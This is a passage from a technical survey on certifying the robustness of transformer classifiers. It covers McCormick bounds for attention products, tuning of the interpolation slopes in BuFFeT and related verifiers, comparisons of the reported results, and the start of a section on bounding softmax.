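| (x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 | xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y | x = l_x and y = l_y |
| (u_x − x)(u_y − y) ≥ 0 | xy ≥ u_y x + u_x y − u_x u_y | x = u_x and y = u_y |
| (x − l_x)(u_y − y) ≥ 0 | xy ≤ u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y | x = l_x and y = u_y |
| (u_x − x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 | xy ≤ l_y x + u_x y − u_x l_y | x = u_x and y = l_y |

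These are the McCormick planes, which date from 1976 and are standard in global optimisation. The gap between the product and each plane is the expression on the left of the table, so it is zero on two edges of the rectangle. *On convex envelopes of bilinear terms over polygonal domains* (Göß, Krause and colleagues, 2026) writes the gap for an arbitrary plane ax + by + c as (x − b)(y − a) − (ab + c). For a McCormick plane, ab + c is zero and the point (b, a) is a corner of the rectangle.

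*Some Results on the Strength of Relaxations of Multilinear Functions* (Luedtke, Namazifar and Linderoth, 2010) credits Al-Khayyal and Falk with proving that the four planes together describe the convex hull of the product's graph. The maximum of the two lower planes is therefore the tightest convex lower bound on the rectangle, and the minimum of the two upper planes is the tightest concave upper bound.

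### The planes on one rectangle

For x between 0 and 2 and y between −1 and 3, the lower planes are −x and 3x + 2y − 6, and the upper planes are 3x and −x + 2y + 2. The table compares all four planes with the product at five points.

| (x, y) | xy | −x | 3x + 2y − 6 | 3x | −x + 2y + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| (1.5, 0) | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
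| (0.5, 0) | 0 | −0.5 | −4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (1.5, 2) | 3 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |

Neither upper plane is closer to the product everywhere. At (0.5, 2), the first is too high by 0.5 and the second by 4.5. At (1.5, 0), these errors are swapped. The lower planes' errors swap in the same way between (0.5, 0) and (1.5, 2). At the centre (1, 1), both upper planes are too high by 2 and both lower planes are too low by 2.

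A plane can be looser than an interval. Interval arithmetic bounds this product between −2 and 6, but the upper plane −x + 2y + 2 reaches 8 at (0, 3), where the product is 0. Planes are still useful because terms from shared inputs can cancel during substitution.

### One plane on each side

Shi and colleagues bound every product with the first lower plane and the first upper plane in the table of inequalities. Both planes are exact along the edge x = l_x, and the distance between them is (u_y − l_y)(x − l_x). If x is a query entry, the bounds are exact at that entry's lowest value and furthest apart at its highest. In the example, the planes are −x and 3x, which meet at x = 0 and are 8 apart at x = 2.

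Shi and colleagues justify this choice by the gap between plane and product, averaged uniformly over the rectangle. Along any line parallel to an axis, the gap changes linearly, so its minimum over the rectangle occurs at a corner. A plane is therefore sound if it is on the correct side of the product at all four corners. Among such planes, they look for the one with the smallest average gap, solving separately for planes that touch the product at x = l_x and at x = u_x. Both cases yield the same average gap, so they adopt the first and give the second in an appendix.

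A shorter argument leads to the same result. Write μ_x and μ_y for the centres of the two intervals, and r_x and r_y for their half-widths. The average of a plane over a rectangle is its value at the centre. The average of xy is also its value at the centre, μ_x μ_y. The average gap is therefore just the gap at the centre. Any upper plane must be at least as high as the product at the corners (l_x, l_y) and (u_x, u_y), and the centre lies halfway between them. Its height at the centre is therefore at least

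½(l_x l_y + u_x u_y) = μ_x μ_y + r_x r_y.

Both upper McCormick planes touch the product at those two corners, so both achieve the minimum average gap, r_x r_y. The same holds for the lower planes at the other two corners. In the example, the half-widths are 1 and 2, which is why the gap at the centre is 2.

The error r_x r_y depends on the size of the perturbation. If either factor is a fixed number, its half-width is zero and the bound is exact. In the first attention layer, the half-widths of queries and keys are proportional to ε, so doubling ε quadruples the error. Halving both intervals divides the error by four, so splitting a rectangle into smaller ones can help.

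Another approach reduces the product to functions of one variable using the identity xy = ¼((x + y)² − (x − y)²). The verifier can then bound each square with a chord above and a tangent below. With tangents at the midpoints, the average gap is ¼(r_x + r_y)², which equals r_x r_y when the half-widths are equal and is larger otherwise, so this approach does not reduce the average gap. In the example, the gap is 2.25 instead of 2.

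Quotients are harder to bound than products because x/y is curved along edges where x is fixed. The smallest gap between the function and a plane can therefore fall between two corners, so checking the corners isn't enough to prove that the bound is sound. Shi and colleagues instead bound 1/y first, then use the product planes to bound x times the result.

Both pairs of planes have the same average gap, so that measure gives no reason to prefer either. However, always using the first pair can produce different certified radii for equivalent networks. Reversing the signs of the weights that produce one query entry and the matching key entry leaves the product of the two entries unchanged, so the network computes the same function. But each entry's new lowest value is minus its old highest value, so the fixed rule selects what used to be the second pair.

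### The cost of keeping both planes

The lower of the two upper planes at each point is the tightest concave upper bound, but it has a crease, and CROWN needs a single linear function to substitute. Liu and colleagues point out that a verifier that carried both planes forward would have to handle exponentially many combinations. A score with 64 query entries has 64 products with two upper planes each, which gives 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible linear upper bounds. Every later product would multiply that number.

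A convex solver avoids this enumeration by adding a variable for the product and constraining it with all four planes. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) does this for selected pairs of numbers in a neural network. In attention, the 65,536 products in the earlier example of a single head's scores would require 262,144 inequalities. The solver would also have to rerun for each quantity that needs a bound, whereas CROWN computes its bounds by matrix multiplication. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) describes these products as non-trivial to encode in a convex program and leaves tight convex bounds on them to future work.

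Even with both planes, bounding products one at a time can give looser bounds on their sum than necessary. In *Bounding the gap between the McCormick relaxation and the convex hull*, Boland, Dey and colleagues (2015) determine exactly when this happens. Each number can be drawn as a point, with a line joining two points whenever the sum contains their product. If the lines form no closed loop, adding the bounds for the individual products gives the tightest convex bounds on the sum. A single attention score meets this condition because each query entry multiplies only one key entry.

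Combinations of several scores can fail it. Take two queries and two keys with one entry each, all between −1 and 1, and suppose that the later layers combine the four scores as

q₁k₁ + q₁k₂ + q₂k₁ − q₂k₂ = q₁(k₁ + k₂) + q₂(k₁ − k₂).

This sum never exceeds 2, but bounding each product separately allows 4. The lines form a loop with three positive products and one negative. Boland and colleagues prove that separate bounds match the best convex ones only if every loop has an even number of positive products and an even number of negative ones. For sums of all pairwise products of n numbers, with a random sign on each product, they show that separate bounds can be looser than the best convex ones by a factor that grows with √n.

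These results treat the entries as independent within their intervals. In a transformer they are usually related, which adds a further loss.

### Quadratic bounds and their tangent planes

Huang and colleagues replace the fixed plane with a family of planes, which they obtain from a curved bound. The construction is easiest to follow after rescaling the rectangle to a square. Let s = (x − μ_x)/r_x and t = (y − μ_y)/r_y, so that both run from −1 to 1. Then

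xy = μ_y x + μ_x y − μ_x μ_y + r_x r_y st.

Everything except the last term is linear, so it remains to bound st. Its graph curves upwards along the diagonal s = t and downwards along the other diagonal. Adding ½(s² + t²) cancels the downward curvature exactly, and subtracting 1 brings the result below st:

st ≥ ½(s + t)² − 1.

The gap is 1 − ½(s² + t²), which is never negative on the square and vanishes only at the corners. Subtracting the same curvature instead gives the concave upper bound st ≤ 1 − ½(s − t)², with the same gap. In the original variables, the lower bound is

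L(x, y) = xy + (r_y/2r_x)(x − μ_x)² + (r_x/2r_y)(y − μ_y)² − r_x r_y.

The averages of s² and t² over the square are both 1/3, so the average gap is two thirds of r_x r_y, compared with r_x r_y for a plane. Huang and colleagues prove that no convex quadratic lower bound has a smaller average gap.

| Upper bound on xy | Average gap | Average gap in the example |
|---|---|---|
| One McCormick plane | r_x r_y | 2 |
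| Quadratic bound | ⅔ r_x r_y | 1.33 |
| The lower of the two McCormick planes at each point | ⅓ r_x r_y | 0.67 |

The quadratic bound is thus tighter on average than one McCormick plane. It is looser on average than the two planes together and cannot be tighter at any point, because they form the tightest concave upper bound. Its advantage is that it is smooth. A verifier cannot substitute a quadratic function into CROWN, but it can substitute a tangent plane. The tangent planes are valid bounds on the product because they lie below a convex lower bound and above a concave upper bound.

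For a tangent to the upper bound at the point (s₀, t₀), let d = s₀ − t₀. Then

st ≤ 1 − d(s − t) + ½d².

Changing d tilts the plane. Huang and colleagues adjust both coordinates of the tangent point, but only the difference d affects the plane, because the quadratic bound is linear in one direction. At the centre, d = 0 and the average gap is r_x r_y, the same as for the McCormick planes. A nonzero d adds ½d² r_x r_y, so the average gap reaches 3r_x r_y at the two corners where d = ±2. Huang and colleagues start at the centre and move the tangent points by gradient descent, with the lower bound on the margin as the objective. They also interpolate between the two McCormick planes, and this method certified larger average radii than the tangent planes in all their main tests.

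### Why the smallest average gap can fail

A tangent plane away from the centre has a larger average gap, yet it can prove properties that the planes with the smallest average gap cannot. Suppose that a query entry x and a key entry y depend on the same coordinate w of a perturbed word:

x = 1 + w and y = 1 − 2w, with w between −1 and 1.

This produces the same intervals as before, 0 to 2 for x and −1 to 3 for y. Let the margin be 3.5 − xy. The product equals 1 − w − 2w², which reaches its maximum of 1.125 at w = −¼. The true lowest margin is therefore 2.375, so the prediction never changes. To prove this, the verifier replaces xy with an upper plane and finds the plane's highest value over all w.

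| Upper plane | Average gap | Highest value for any w | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2 | 6 | −2.5 |
| −x + 2y + 2 | 2 | 8 | −4.5 |
| x + y + 1 (tangent at the centre) | 2 | 4 | −0.5 |
| 1.5x + 0.75y + 0.8125 (tangent with d = −¼) | 2.0625 | 3.0625 | 0.4375 |

Only the last plane certifies the prediction, although it has the largest average gap. After substitution, its terms in w cancel, because 1.5(1 + w) + 0.75(1 − 2w) = 2.25, and the bound is a constant 3.0625. The other planes still vary with w, so the verifier has to use their highest value on the interval.

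The average gap does not reflect this because it weights every point in the rectangle equally. As w changes, (x, y) moves only along the diagonal from (0, 3) to (2, −1), so a plane that is loose near the other two corners does not weaken the bound here. The average also does not account for how the rest of the network uses the product. If the margin contained +xy instead of −xy, the verifier would use the lower plane, and the upper plane would not matter.

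Huang and colleagues argue that verification depends on the gap at the worst-case input, the one with the lowest true margin, rather than on the average gap. If the lower bound on the margin is not positive at that input, the proof fails no matter how tight the bound is elsewhere. But a small gap there is not sufficient. At w = −¼, the plane 3x equals 2.25, closer to the true product of 1.125 than any other plane in the table. Its proof still fails, because 3x rises to 6 at w = 1. The bound must be positive at its own lowest point, which can differ from the input with the lowest true margin. Neither input is known in advance, so it makes sense to tune the planes by optimizing the final bound directly.

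Tuning cannot remove all of the error. At w = 0, where the two factors are at the centre of the rectangle, every valid upper plane is at least 3, so no plane can give a bound below 3 on this product. The true maximum is 1.125. The difference arises because the planes must hold over the whole rectangle, including points the two factors cannot reach together. On the diagonal alone, the product is a concave function of w, so its tightest concave upper bound is the product itself.

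Göß and colleagues develop an algorithm that computes the tightest convex lower bound on xy when (x, y) lies in a given polygon instead of a full rectangle. On a library of optimisation problems, bounds from polygons with horizontal and vertical edges gave tighter relaxations and reduced the total number of cases the solver had to examine, with similar running times. A transformer verifier would first need to find a valid polygon for each product, and a single attention head can have tens of thousands of products.

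## Writing the two planes as a ReLU and tuning its slope

CROWN cannot use both upper McCormick planes because they meet at a crease. A ReLU has the same kind of crease, which CROWN already replaces with a line. Liu and colleagues' verifier BuFFeT therefore writes the two planes as a ReLU, then chooses the ReLU's slope with methods from ReLU verification.

### The identity

Let U₁ be the upper plane that Shi and colleagues use, and U₂ the other one:

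U₁ = u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y

U₂ = l_y x + u_x y − u_x l_y

The lower of the two at each point is

min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂).

If U₁ is the lower plane, the ReLU is zero, so the right-hand side equals U₁. If U₂ is lower, the ReLU equals U₁ − U₂, so the right-hand side equals U₂.

The ReLU has a minus sign in front of it, so a lower bound on the ReLU gives an upper bound on the whole expression. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies below ReLU(z). Replacing the ReLU by such a line gives

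xy ≤ U₁ − α(U₁ − U₂) = (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂.

The result is a plane, and it is sound for every α between 0 and 1. The ReLU's upper line is not used, because substituting it would give a plane that lies below the minimum and could fall below the product. The same method applies to the two lower planes L₁ and L₂, since max(L₁, L₂) = L₁ + ReLU(L₂ − L₁), and again only the ReLU's lower line is needed. Each product therefore has two free slopes, one for its upper plane and one for its lower plane.

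Setting α = 0 recovers the planes of Shi and colleagues, and α = 1 gives the other pair. Setting α = ½ gives the tangent plane at the centre of the rectangle.

### The same planes by interpolation

The formula (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂ is a weighted average of two planes. If both planes are at least xy, so is their average, which proves soundness without any ReLU. Huang and colleagues found the planes this way, observing that averaging two planes with the smallest average gap gives a plane with the same average gap. They moved between the two planes with a parameter that runs from −1 to 1 and equals 2α − 1.

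Both papers appeared in 2026, but *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) had already derived the same interpolation in an appendix. That paper describes GenBaB, a system that is part of α,β-CROWN, which is built on auto_LiRPA. *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham, 2025) also mentions GenBaB's tunable bounds for products.

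It is less clear when the library first included tuned product planes. The September 2023 changelog entry for Verified-Intelligence's *auto_LiRPA* (2020) lists GenBaB and tunable bounds for sine, cosine and GELU, but not multiplication. The library's documentation lists alpha-CROWN and GenBaB as supported algorithms. Someone certifying a transformer can therefore try tuned product planes in existing software before implementing either of the 2026 methods. Neither 2026 paper compares its results with α,β-CROWN.

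The three papers number the planes differently:

| Source | Value for U₁ and L₁ | Value for the centre tangent | Value for U₂ and L₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| Huang and colleagues | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shi, Jin and colleagues | 1 | ½ | 0 |

The ReLU identity shows that the interpolation weight is the slope of a ReLU's lower line, so methods for choosing that slope also apply to products. The identity adds no new planes, but a verifier could also use it to split into cases at the crease where the two planes meet, as complete verifiers do with ordinary ReLUs.

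### Why other planes are unnecessary

For every valid upper plane, some interpolated plane is at least as low everywhere on the rectangle, so a verifier can't get a tighter bound by searching over all planes above the product instead of only the interpolated ones.

The corners are enough to prove this. We can rescale the rectangle to a square on which s and t run from −1 to 1, and bound st there. A valid plane must have a height of at least 1 at the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and at least −1 at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The interpolated plane is 1 + (1 − 2α)(s − t). Its height is 1 at the first two corners, and 3 − 4α and 4α − 1 at the other two. The last two heights sum to 2 for every α.

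On any plane, the heights at one pair of opposite corners have the same sum as the heights at the other pair. The heights of a valid plane at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) thus sum to at least 2. We can therefore choose an α between 0 and 1 that makes the interpolated plane no higher than the valid plane at either of these corners. It is then no higher at any of the four corners, and so no higher anywhere between them.

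The argument also explains why interpolation did better than tangent planes in Huang and colleagues' tests. A tangent to their quadratic bound has the form 1 − d(s − t) + ½d². For d between −1 and 1, the interpolated plane with 2α − 1 = d has the same tilt but is ½d² lower. Steeper tangents are never lower than U₁ or U₂. So no upper tangent plane improves on interpolation, and the same is true of the lower planes.

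### Tuning one product

Take the earlier example, in which x = 1 + w and y = 1 − 2w depend on the same coordinate w, which runs from −1 to 1. The margin is 3.5 − xy. The two upper planes are U₁ = 3x and U₂ = −x + 2y + 2, so the interpolated plane is

(3 − 4α)x + 2αy + 2α.

Substituting x and y turns this into 3 + (3 − 8α)w, whose highest value is 3 + |3 − 8α|.

| α | Plane | After substitution | Highest value | Lower bound on the margin |
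|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3x | 3 + 3w | 6 | −2.5 |
| 1/4 | 2x + 0.5y + 0.5 | 3 + w | 4 | −0.5 |
| 3/8 | 1.5x + 0.75y + 0.75 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 1/2 | x + y + 1 | 3 − w | 4 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −x + 2y + 2 | 3 − 5w | 8 | −4.5 |

Any α between 5/16 and 7/16 certifies the prediction. The best choice, α = 3/8, makes the terms in w cancel and gives an upper bound of 3, the lowest that any plane can achieve here.

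Here, one well-chosen plane gives the same bound as keeping both. After substitution, the two planes are 3 + 3w and 3 − 5w, and the lower of the two reaches its maximum of 3 at w = 0.

The best slope depends on the size of the perturbation. If w ranges from −ε to ε and ε is at least ¼, the best slope is α = ½ − 1/(8ε), where the terms in w cancel. For smaller ε, it is α = 0. A binary search for the certified radius should therefore retune α at each new ε. In this example, the certified radius is about 0.73 with α = 0, 0.57 with α = 1 and 1.12 with tuning. The true radius is unlimited, because the product is at most 1.125 for every w.

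### The area rule and its tie

BuFFeT has two versions, which differ in how they choose α. The simpler version, r-BuFFeT, applies DeepPoly's area rule to the new ReLU. It computes the lowest value l and highest value u of U₁ − U₂, then sets α = 1 if u > −l and α = 0 if u < −l.

Liu and colleagues compute l and u from the ends of the intervals for x and y. A short calculation, which their paper does not include, shows that the two sides then always tie. The difference between the planes is

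U₁ − U₂ = (u_y − l_y)x − (u_x − l_x)y − l_x u_y + u_x l_y.

The difference between the two upper planes is highest at x = u_x and y = l_y, where it equals (u_x − l_x)(u_y − l_y), the product of the two interval widths. At the opposite corner, x = l_x and y = u_y, it equals minus the same number, so l = −u for every product. In the example, the widths are 2 and 4, so the difference runs from −8 to 8. The same relation holds for the lower planes.

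When l = −u, the area between the ReLU's upper line and its lower line αz is u² for every slope α from 0 to 1. Likewise, the interpolated planes all have the same average gap, so no rule based on an average can rank them.

The rule as stated has no case for u = −l, so the outcome depends on the implementation. For ordinary ReLUs, Liu and colleagues describe the rule in an appendix as slope 0 if the negative range is larger and slope 1 otherwise. With that convention, r-BuFFeT would use U₂ and L₂ for every product, making it the method of Shi and colleagues with the other pair of planes. Rounding errors might instead break ties more or less at random. The program might also compute the range of U₁ − U₂ by substituting x and y back to the input, which would account for their dependence on each other.

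Even this substitution would leave a tie in the first attention layer, where queries and keys are affine functions of the perturbed embeddings. At the original input, both are at the centre of their intervals, where U₁ = U₂. Moving an embedding in opposite directions from there changes U₁ − U₂ by opposite amounts, so its range is symmetric about zero. In the example, U₁ − U₂ becomes 8w, which still runs from −8 to 8 even though the best slope is 3/8. In later layers, the linear bounds on x and y need not be symmetric, so the rule could avoid a tie.

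r-BuFFeT certified larger radii than the baseline on most tasks. If the ranges come from the interval ends, the area criterion cannot explain this, but a switch to the other pair of planes might. For the query-key products, neither pair should have a general advantage, because reversing the signs of the weights swaps them. Attention weights, however, are never negative. If the attention weight takes the role of x in the weighted sum, one pair is exact at its lowest value and the other at its highest. No change of sign swaps the pairs in this case, so one could be better in general.

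### Gradient descent on the margin

The other version, o-BuFFeT, tunes every slope to raise the lower bound on the margin. It follows alpha-CROWN, which *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced for ReLU networks.

1. Choose a starting value between 0 and 1 for each slope.
2. Propagate the linear bounds through the network and compute the lower bound L on the margin.
3. Use automatic differentiation to find how L changes with each slope.
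4. Move every slope a small step in the direction that raises L, and clip any slope that leaves the range from 0 to 1.
5. Stop if L is positive. Otherwise return to step 2, until the time runs out.

Every set of slopes the search tries gives a sound bound, so the search doesn't have to converge, and an error in the gradient can waste time without producing a false certificate. In the example, L = 0.5 − |3 − 8α|. Starting from α = 0 with a step size of 0.01, plain gradient ascent reaches α = 0.32 after four steps, where L = 0.06, which certifies the prediction.

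For ReLU networks, tuning the slopes can give the same output bound as a much slower method, solving a linear program that confines every ReLU to its triangle. The two bounds are equal when the slopes are the best possible and both methods use the same intermediate bounds. This follows from a result by Salman and colleagues, cited by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, that the slopes correspond to the linear program's dual variables.

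The correspondence extends to products. Suppose a linear program has a variable z for the product, with the constraints z ≤ U₁ and z ≤ U₂. Its dual gives these constraints nonnegative weights λ₁ and λ₂ and uses the combination λ₁U₁ + λ₂U₂. Dividing by λ₁ + λ₂ gives the interpolated plane with α = λ₂/(λ₁ + λ₂). With fixed intermediate bounds and a fully backward pass, tuning can therefore recover everything a linear program would gain from keeping both planes, without the exponential number of combinations. The mixed scheme can lose some of this gain because it stores one pair of linear functions for each attention output.

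### Tuning the intermediate bounds too

The slopes in early layers also affect the intermediate bounds in later ones. Xu, Zhang and colleagues point out that alpha-CROWN can therefore give tighter results than the linear program, which keeps its intermediate bounds fixed while it optimizes the output.

This effect should be strong in attention, where the average gap of a product plane is r_x r_y, the product of the two half-widths. If better slopes in one layer narrow the query and key intervals in the next by 10 per cent each, the gap falls by 19 per cent. The tighter scores then narrow later intervals. Huang and colleagues measured this on three-layer models by tuning the slopes to reduce the total width of the intervals in each layer. The tuned intervals were narrower than the baseline's, and the advantage grew with depth. They used a perturbation of 0.3 in the 2-norm, larger than the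 average radius that any of their methods could certify on those models, so this test measures tightness rather than successful proofs.

Tuning the slopes cannot fully make up for loose intermediate bounds. Chevalier and colleagues tuned tangent lines to sigmoids for 300 steps on randomly generated networks, using intermediate bounds from IBP. On one network with five neurons per layer, their final bound was 32 per cent worse than alpha-CROWN's. They attribute such gaps to auto_LiRPA's tighter intermediate bounds. But on networks with 1,000 neurons per layer, their bounds were slightly better than alpha-CROWN's.

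The ReLU's tunable line passes through the origin, but tunable lines for other activations don't have to. For a GELU whose input range includes zero, GenBaB uses the chord as the upper bound and a tangent as the lower bound. It uses binary search to find the range of tangent points that give valid bounds, then tunes the point within that range by gradient descent. A transformer verifier can tune all these lines together with the product planes.

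### Starting values and wasted steps

In the earlier example, the 65,536 products in one head's scores have 131,072 slopes to tune. Automatic differentiation computes all the gradients in one pass, so the number of slopes is less of a problem than the number of steps.

For a single product with fixed intervals, L is concave in α, as in the example, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a poor local maximum. Concavity is not guaranteed in a deep network, because slopes in one layer multiply those in another and also change the intervals used to build later planes. The best setting is at least as good as the baseline, which is itself one of the settings, but a search may end before finding anything better.

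The starting point therefore matters, and in its main experiments o-BuFFeT starts from random slopes. Liu and colleagues plot the margin bound on three Yelp problems over 1,000 search steps. In one, the random start gives a very loose bound, which becomes positive after about 100 steps but overtakes the baseline only after about 600, so much of the search can go into recovering from a bad start. In another, tuning succeeds where the fixed planes fail: the baseline's bound is negative, and o-BuFFeT's becomes positive after about 800 steps.

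Huang and colleagues start α at about 0.018, almost at the baseline. They keep it between 0 and 1 by writing it as a sigmoid of an unrestricted variable, rather than by clipping it. The sigmoid is nearly flat at this starting point, so a small change in that variable initially changes α about 14 times less than it would at α = ½.

Liu and colleagues suggest, as future work, starting tuning from the baseline's slopes. A simpler safeguard is to run the baseline first and keep whichever bound is higher. The higher of two sound bounds is also sound, so tuning never reduces the certified radius. Running the baseline adds only a small fraction of the time that tuning takes.

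### Results for BuFFeT

Liu and colleagues tested ten models. Eight were standard encoders with one, two, three or six layers, trained on SST or Yelp. The other two were versions of TinyBERT, a compressed BERT with four layers. They ran 140 tasks on each model, or 1,400 in total. In each task, they perturbed one word in the 1-norm and used binary search to find the largest radius the verifier could certify. The baseline was Shi and colleagues' mixed scheme, which uses fixed planes. The standard encoders' normalisation did not divide by the standard deviation, which makes these models easier to verify than ordinary transformers.

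With one layer, both versions of BuFFeT performed about the same as the baseline on SST and slightly better on Yelp. The gains grew with depth, and at six layers the certified radius was up to 1.8 times the baseline's for r-BuFFeT and 3.6 times for o-BuFFeT. On TinyBERT, the largest gain was about 2.7 times.

The gains at one layer are small partly because few products there have a slope to tune. When only one word changes, most products have a fixed factor. Among the scores, both factors are uncertain only where the changed word attends to itself, which is 64 of the 65,536 products in the earlier example. In the weighted sum, only the changed word's value vector is uncertain, so at most 2,048 of the 65,536 products have two uncertain factors.

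The table gives the average time in seconds for each model.

| Model | SST, baseline | SST, r-BuFFeT | SST, o-BuFFeT | Yelp, baseline | Yelp, r-BuFFeT | Yelp, o-BuFFeT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.77 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 2.68 |
| 2 layers | 0.17 | 0.26 | 14.70 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 12.97 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 101.72 | 0.92 | 1.26 | 77.61 |
| 6 layers | 11.38 | 12.57 | 973.50 | 8.05 | 9.43 | 673.42 |
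| TinyBERT | 4.30 | 5.27 | 281.07 | 2.29 | 3.34 | 175.38 |

The rule takes 1.1 to 1.7 times as long as the baseline, and tuning takes 33 to 97 times as long. Each tuning step takes roughly as long as one run of the baseline, so the ratio for tuning does not grow steadily with depth. But the baseline slows down with depth, so a tuned search on a six-layer SST model takes about 16 minutes.

Neither version beat the baseline on every task. The area rule did worse on a few tasks with the six-layer Yelp model and both TinyBERT models, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the rule being a heuristic. The tuned version did worse on one task with the three-layer Yelp model, where the search failed to find slopes as good as the baseline's.

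In a smaller test in their appendix, they kept the radius fixed and compared lower bounds on the margin for the three-layer SST model. After 100 steps from α = 0, tuning had raised the bound by only 0.46 per cent on average. This is consistent with the larger gains in radius, because at a small radius most of the margin remains whichever planes the verifier uses. In the example with x = 1 + w and y = 1 − 2w, tuning raises the margin bound by only 2.7 per cent at ε = 0.3 but increases the certified radius by 52 per cent. Still, the test does not suggest that tuning typically gives a large improvement on three-layer models.

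### Results for interpolation and tangent planes

The table gives the average certified radii in the 2-norm that Huang and colleagues report. They used encoders with up to three layers and four attention heads. They took 20 correctly classified examples from each dataset, which gave 60 combinations of sentence and word position for Yelp and 50 for SST. The verifier perturbed one word at a time, and the binary search needed about 15 runs per combination.

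| Dataset | Layers | Fixed planes | Tangent planes | Interpolated planes | Gain from interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.3065 | 0.3179 | 0.3232 | 5.4% |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.2109 | 0.2108 | 0.2213 | 4.9% |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.1300 | 0.1356 | 0.1415 | 8.8% |
| SST | 1 | 0.4657 | 0.4306 | 0.4680 | 0.5% |
| SST | 2 | 0.3291 | 0.3351 | 0.3362 | 2.2% |
| SST | 3 | 0.2706 | 0.2728 | 0.2786 | 3.0% |

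The gains are small but consistent in the deeper models. On the three-layer Yelp model, interpolation alone gave the largest radius in 58 of 60 cases, and the fixed planes never did. The results were less clear on the one-layer SST model, where the fixed planes were strictly best in 22 of 50 cases in the 1-norm and interpolation in 21. Since the interpolated family includes the fixed planes, the search failed in those 22 cases to find planes at least as good as the fixed ones.

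Huang and colleagues write in their introduction that their approach verifies 85 per cent of the instances that existing methods cannot. Their experiments support a weaker claim, which they also make, that their method performed better than the baseline in more than 85 per cent of cases. A slightly larger radius counts as better, even if both methods would certify the same perturbations of practical interest.

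On three-layer models, their method took up to 100 seconds for one case at a fixed radius, compared with up to 21 seconds for the baseline. With 15 runs, finding one radius could take 25 minutes instead of about five.

Shi, Jin and colleagues tested α,β-CROWN on four small vision transformers that classify CIFAR-10 images, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 1/255. They removed every image that plain CROWN could verify and every image for which an attack succeeded, which left 300 cases across the four models. Without splitting any of them, α,β-CROWN verified 22 and DeepT verified two. The comparison does not separate the effect of tuning the product planes from that of tuning other bounds, but it suggests that tuning alone settles only a small fraction of hard cases.

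### Why the reported gains are not comparable

BuFFeT's 3.6-fold gain is the largest on any task in its group, while the 8.8 per cent gain for interpolation compares averages over 60 cases, so the two figures do not show that BuFFeT is better. The largest gain can come from a single task on which the baseline did unusually badly. Suppose a baseline certifies a radius of 0.1 on 99 tasks and 0.01 on one more. If tuning raises only the last radius, to 0.036, the largest gain is 3.6-fold, but the average radius rises by 0.26 per cent.

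The experiments also differ in depth, norm, model size and number of tuning steps. The 3.6-fold gain comes from six-layer models, while Huang and colleagues tested at most three layers. Both methods search the same family of planes, so the best possible planes are the same for the same network and intermediate bounds. Any difference between the methods must come from the search or from how the verifier propagates the bounds. Measuring it would require running both on the same tasks with the same time limit, and reporting the median and average change in radius along with the maximum. The test should also include α,β-CROWN, which already had these planes.

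## Bounding softmax

Softmax turns one row of attention scores s₁, …, s_K into weights aⱼ = exp(sⱼ)/Σₖ exp(sₖ), each of which depends on every score in the row. The earliest method for transformers splits softmax into smaller operations and bounds them one after another. Later methods bound larger parts of softmax in one step.

A small example helps compare them. A row has three scores, each between 0 and 0.693, so each exponential lies between 1 and 2. The later layers multiply the three softmax weights by 0, 1 and 4 and add the results. The verifier needs the lowest possible total, which is 1.2.

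### Four steps and their errors

Shi and colleagues bound softmax in four steps: the exponentials, their sum, the reciprocal of the sum, and the product of that reciprocal with each exponential. They bound the exponential and the reciprocal with a chord above and a tangent below, and the product with one plane above and one below.

"Robustness Verification for Transformers" bounds the exponential from below with a tangent, preferably at the midpoint of the interval. This bound must stay positive because the sum of exponentials will become a denominator. The tangent at d is e^d(s − d + 1), which is positive at the lower end l only if d is below l + 1, so the paper caps d at l + 0.99.

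The first step loses the most precision when the interval is wide. If a score runs from −2 to 2, the midpoint tangent would be negative at −2, so the verifier has to use the tangent at −1.01. At s = −2 this tangent is 0.0036, while the exponential is 0.135, 37 times as large. If every score in the row has this range and the verifier computes the lowest denominator from these tangents, its upper bound on the reciprocal is 37 times too large. Exponentiating the interval endpoints directly avoids this loss.

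The sum adds no error of its own, but the reciprocal adds a little. In the small case, the denominator lies between 3 and 6, and at 4.5 the chord has height 0.25, while the true reciprocal is 0.222.

The product loses more precision because the numerator is also one of the terms in the denominator. Multiplying a numerator between 1 and 2 by a reciprocal between 1/6 and 1/3 gives a weight between 0.167 and 0.667, but the true range is 0.2 to 0.5. To reach 0.667, the same exponential would have to be 2 in the numerator and 1 in the denominator. The linear bounds keep some of this dependence because they express both factors as functions of the input, but the planes that bound the product must still hold for combinations that cannot occur.

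The largest loss comes after the four steps, when the verifier uses the weights together. Each weight has its own bounds, which don't require the weights to sum to one. Even with the exact range of 0.2 to 0.5 for each weight, the lowest weighted total in the small case is 1 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.0. If the first weight is also at its minimum, the weights sum to only 0.6.

The error grows if the coefficients have a large common part. Adding 10 to each of them should raise the total by exactly 10, from 1.2 to 11.2, because the weights sum to one. But with independent intervals, all three weights drop to 0.2 and the bound is only 0.2 × (10 + 11 + 14) = 7.0. In a transformer, the coefficients come from the value vectors, which can easily have such a common part.

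### Making the weights sum to one

DeepT, the zonotope verifier of Bonaert and colleagues, computes each weight from differences between scores:

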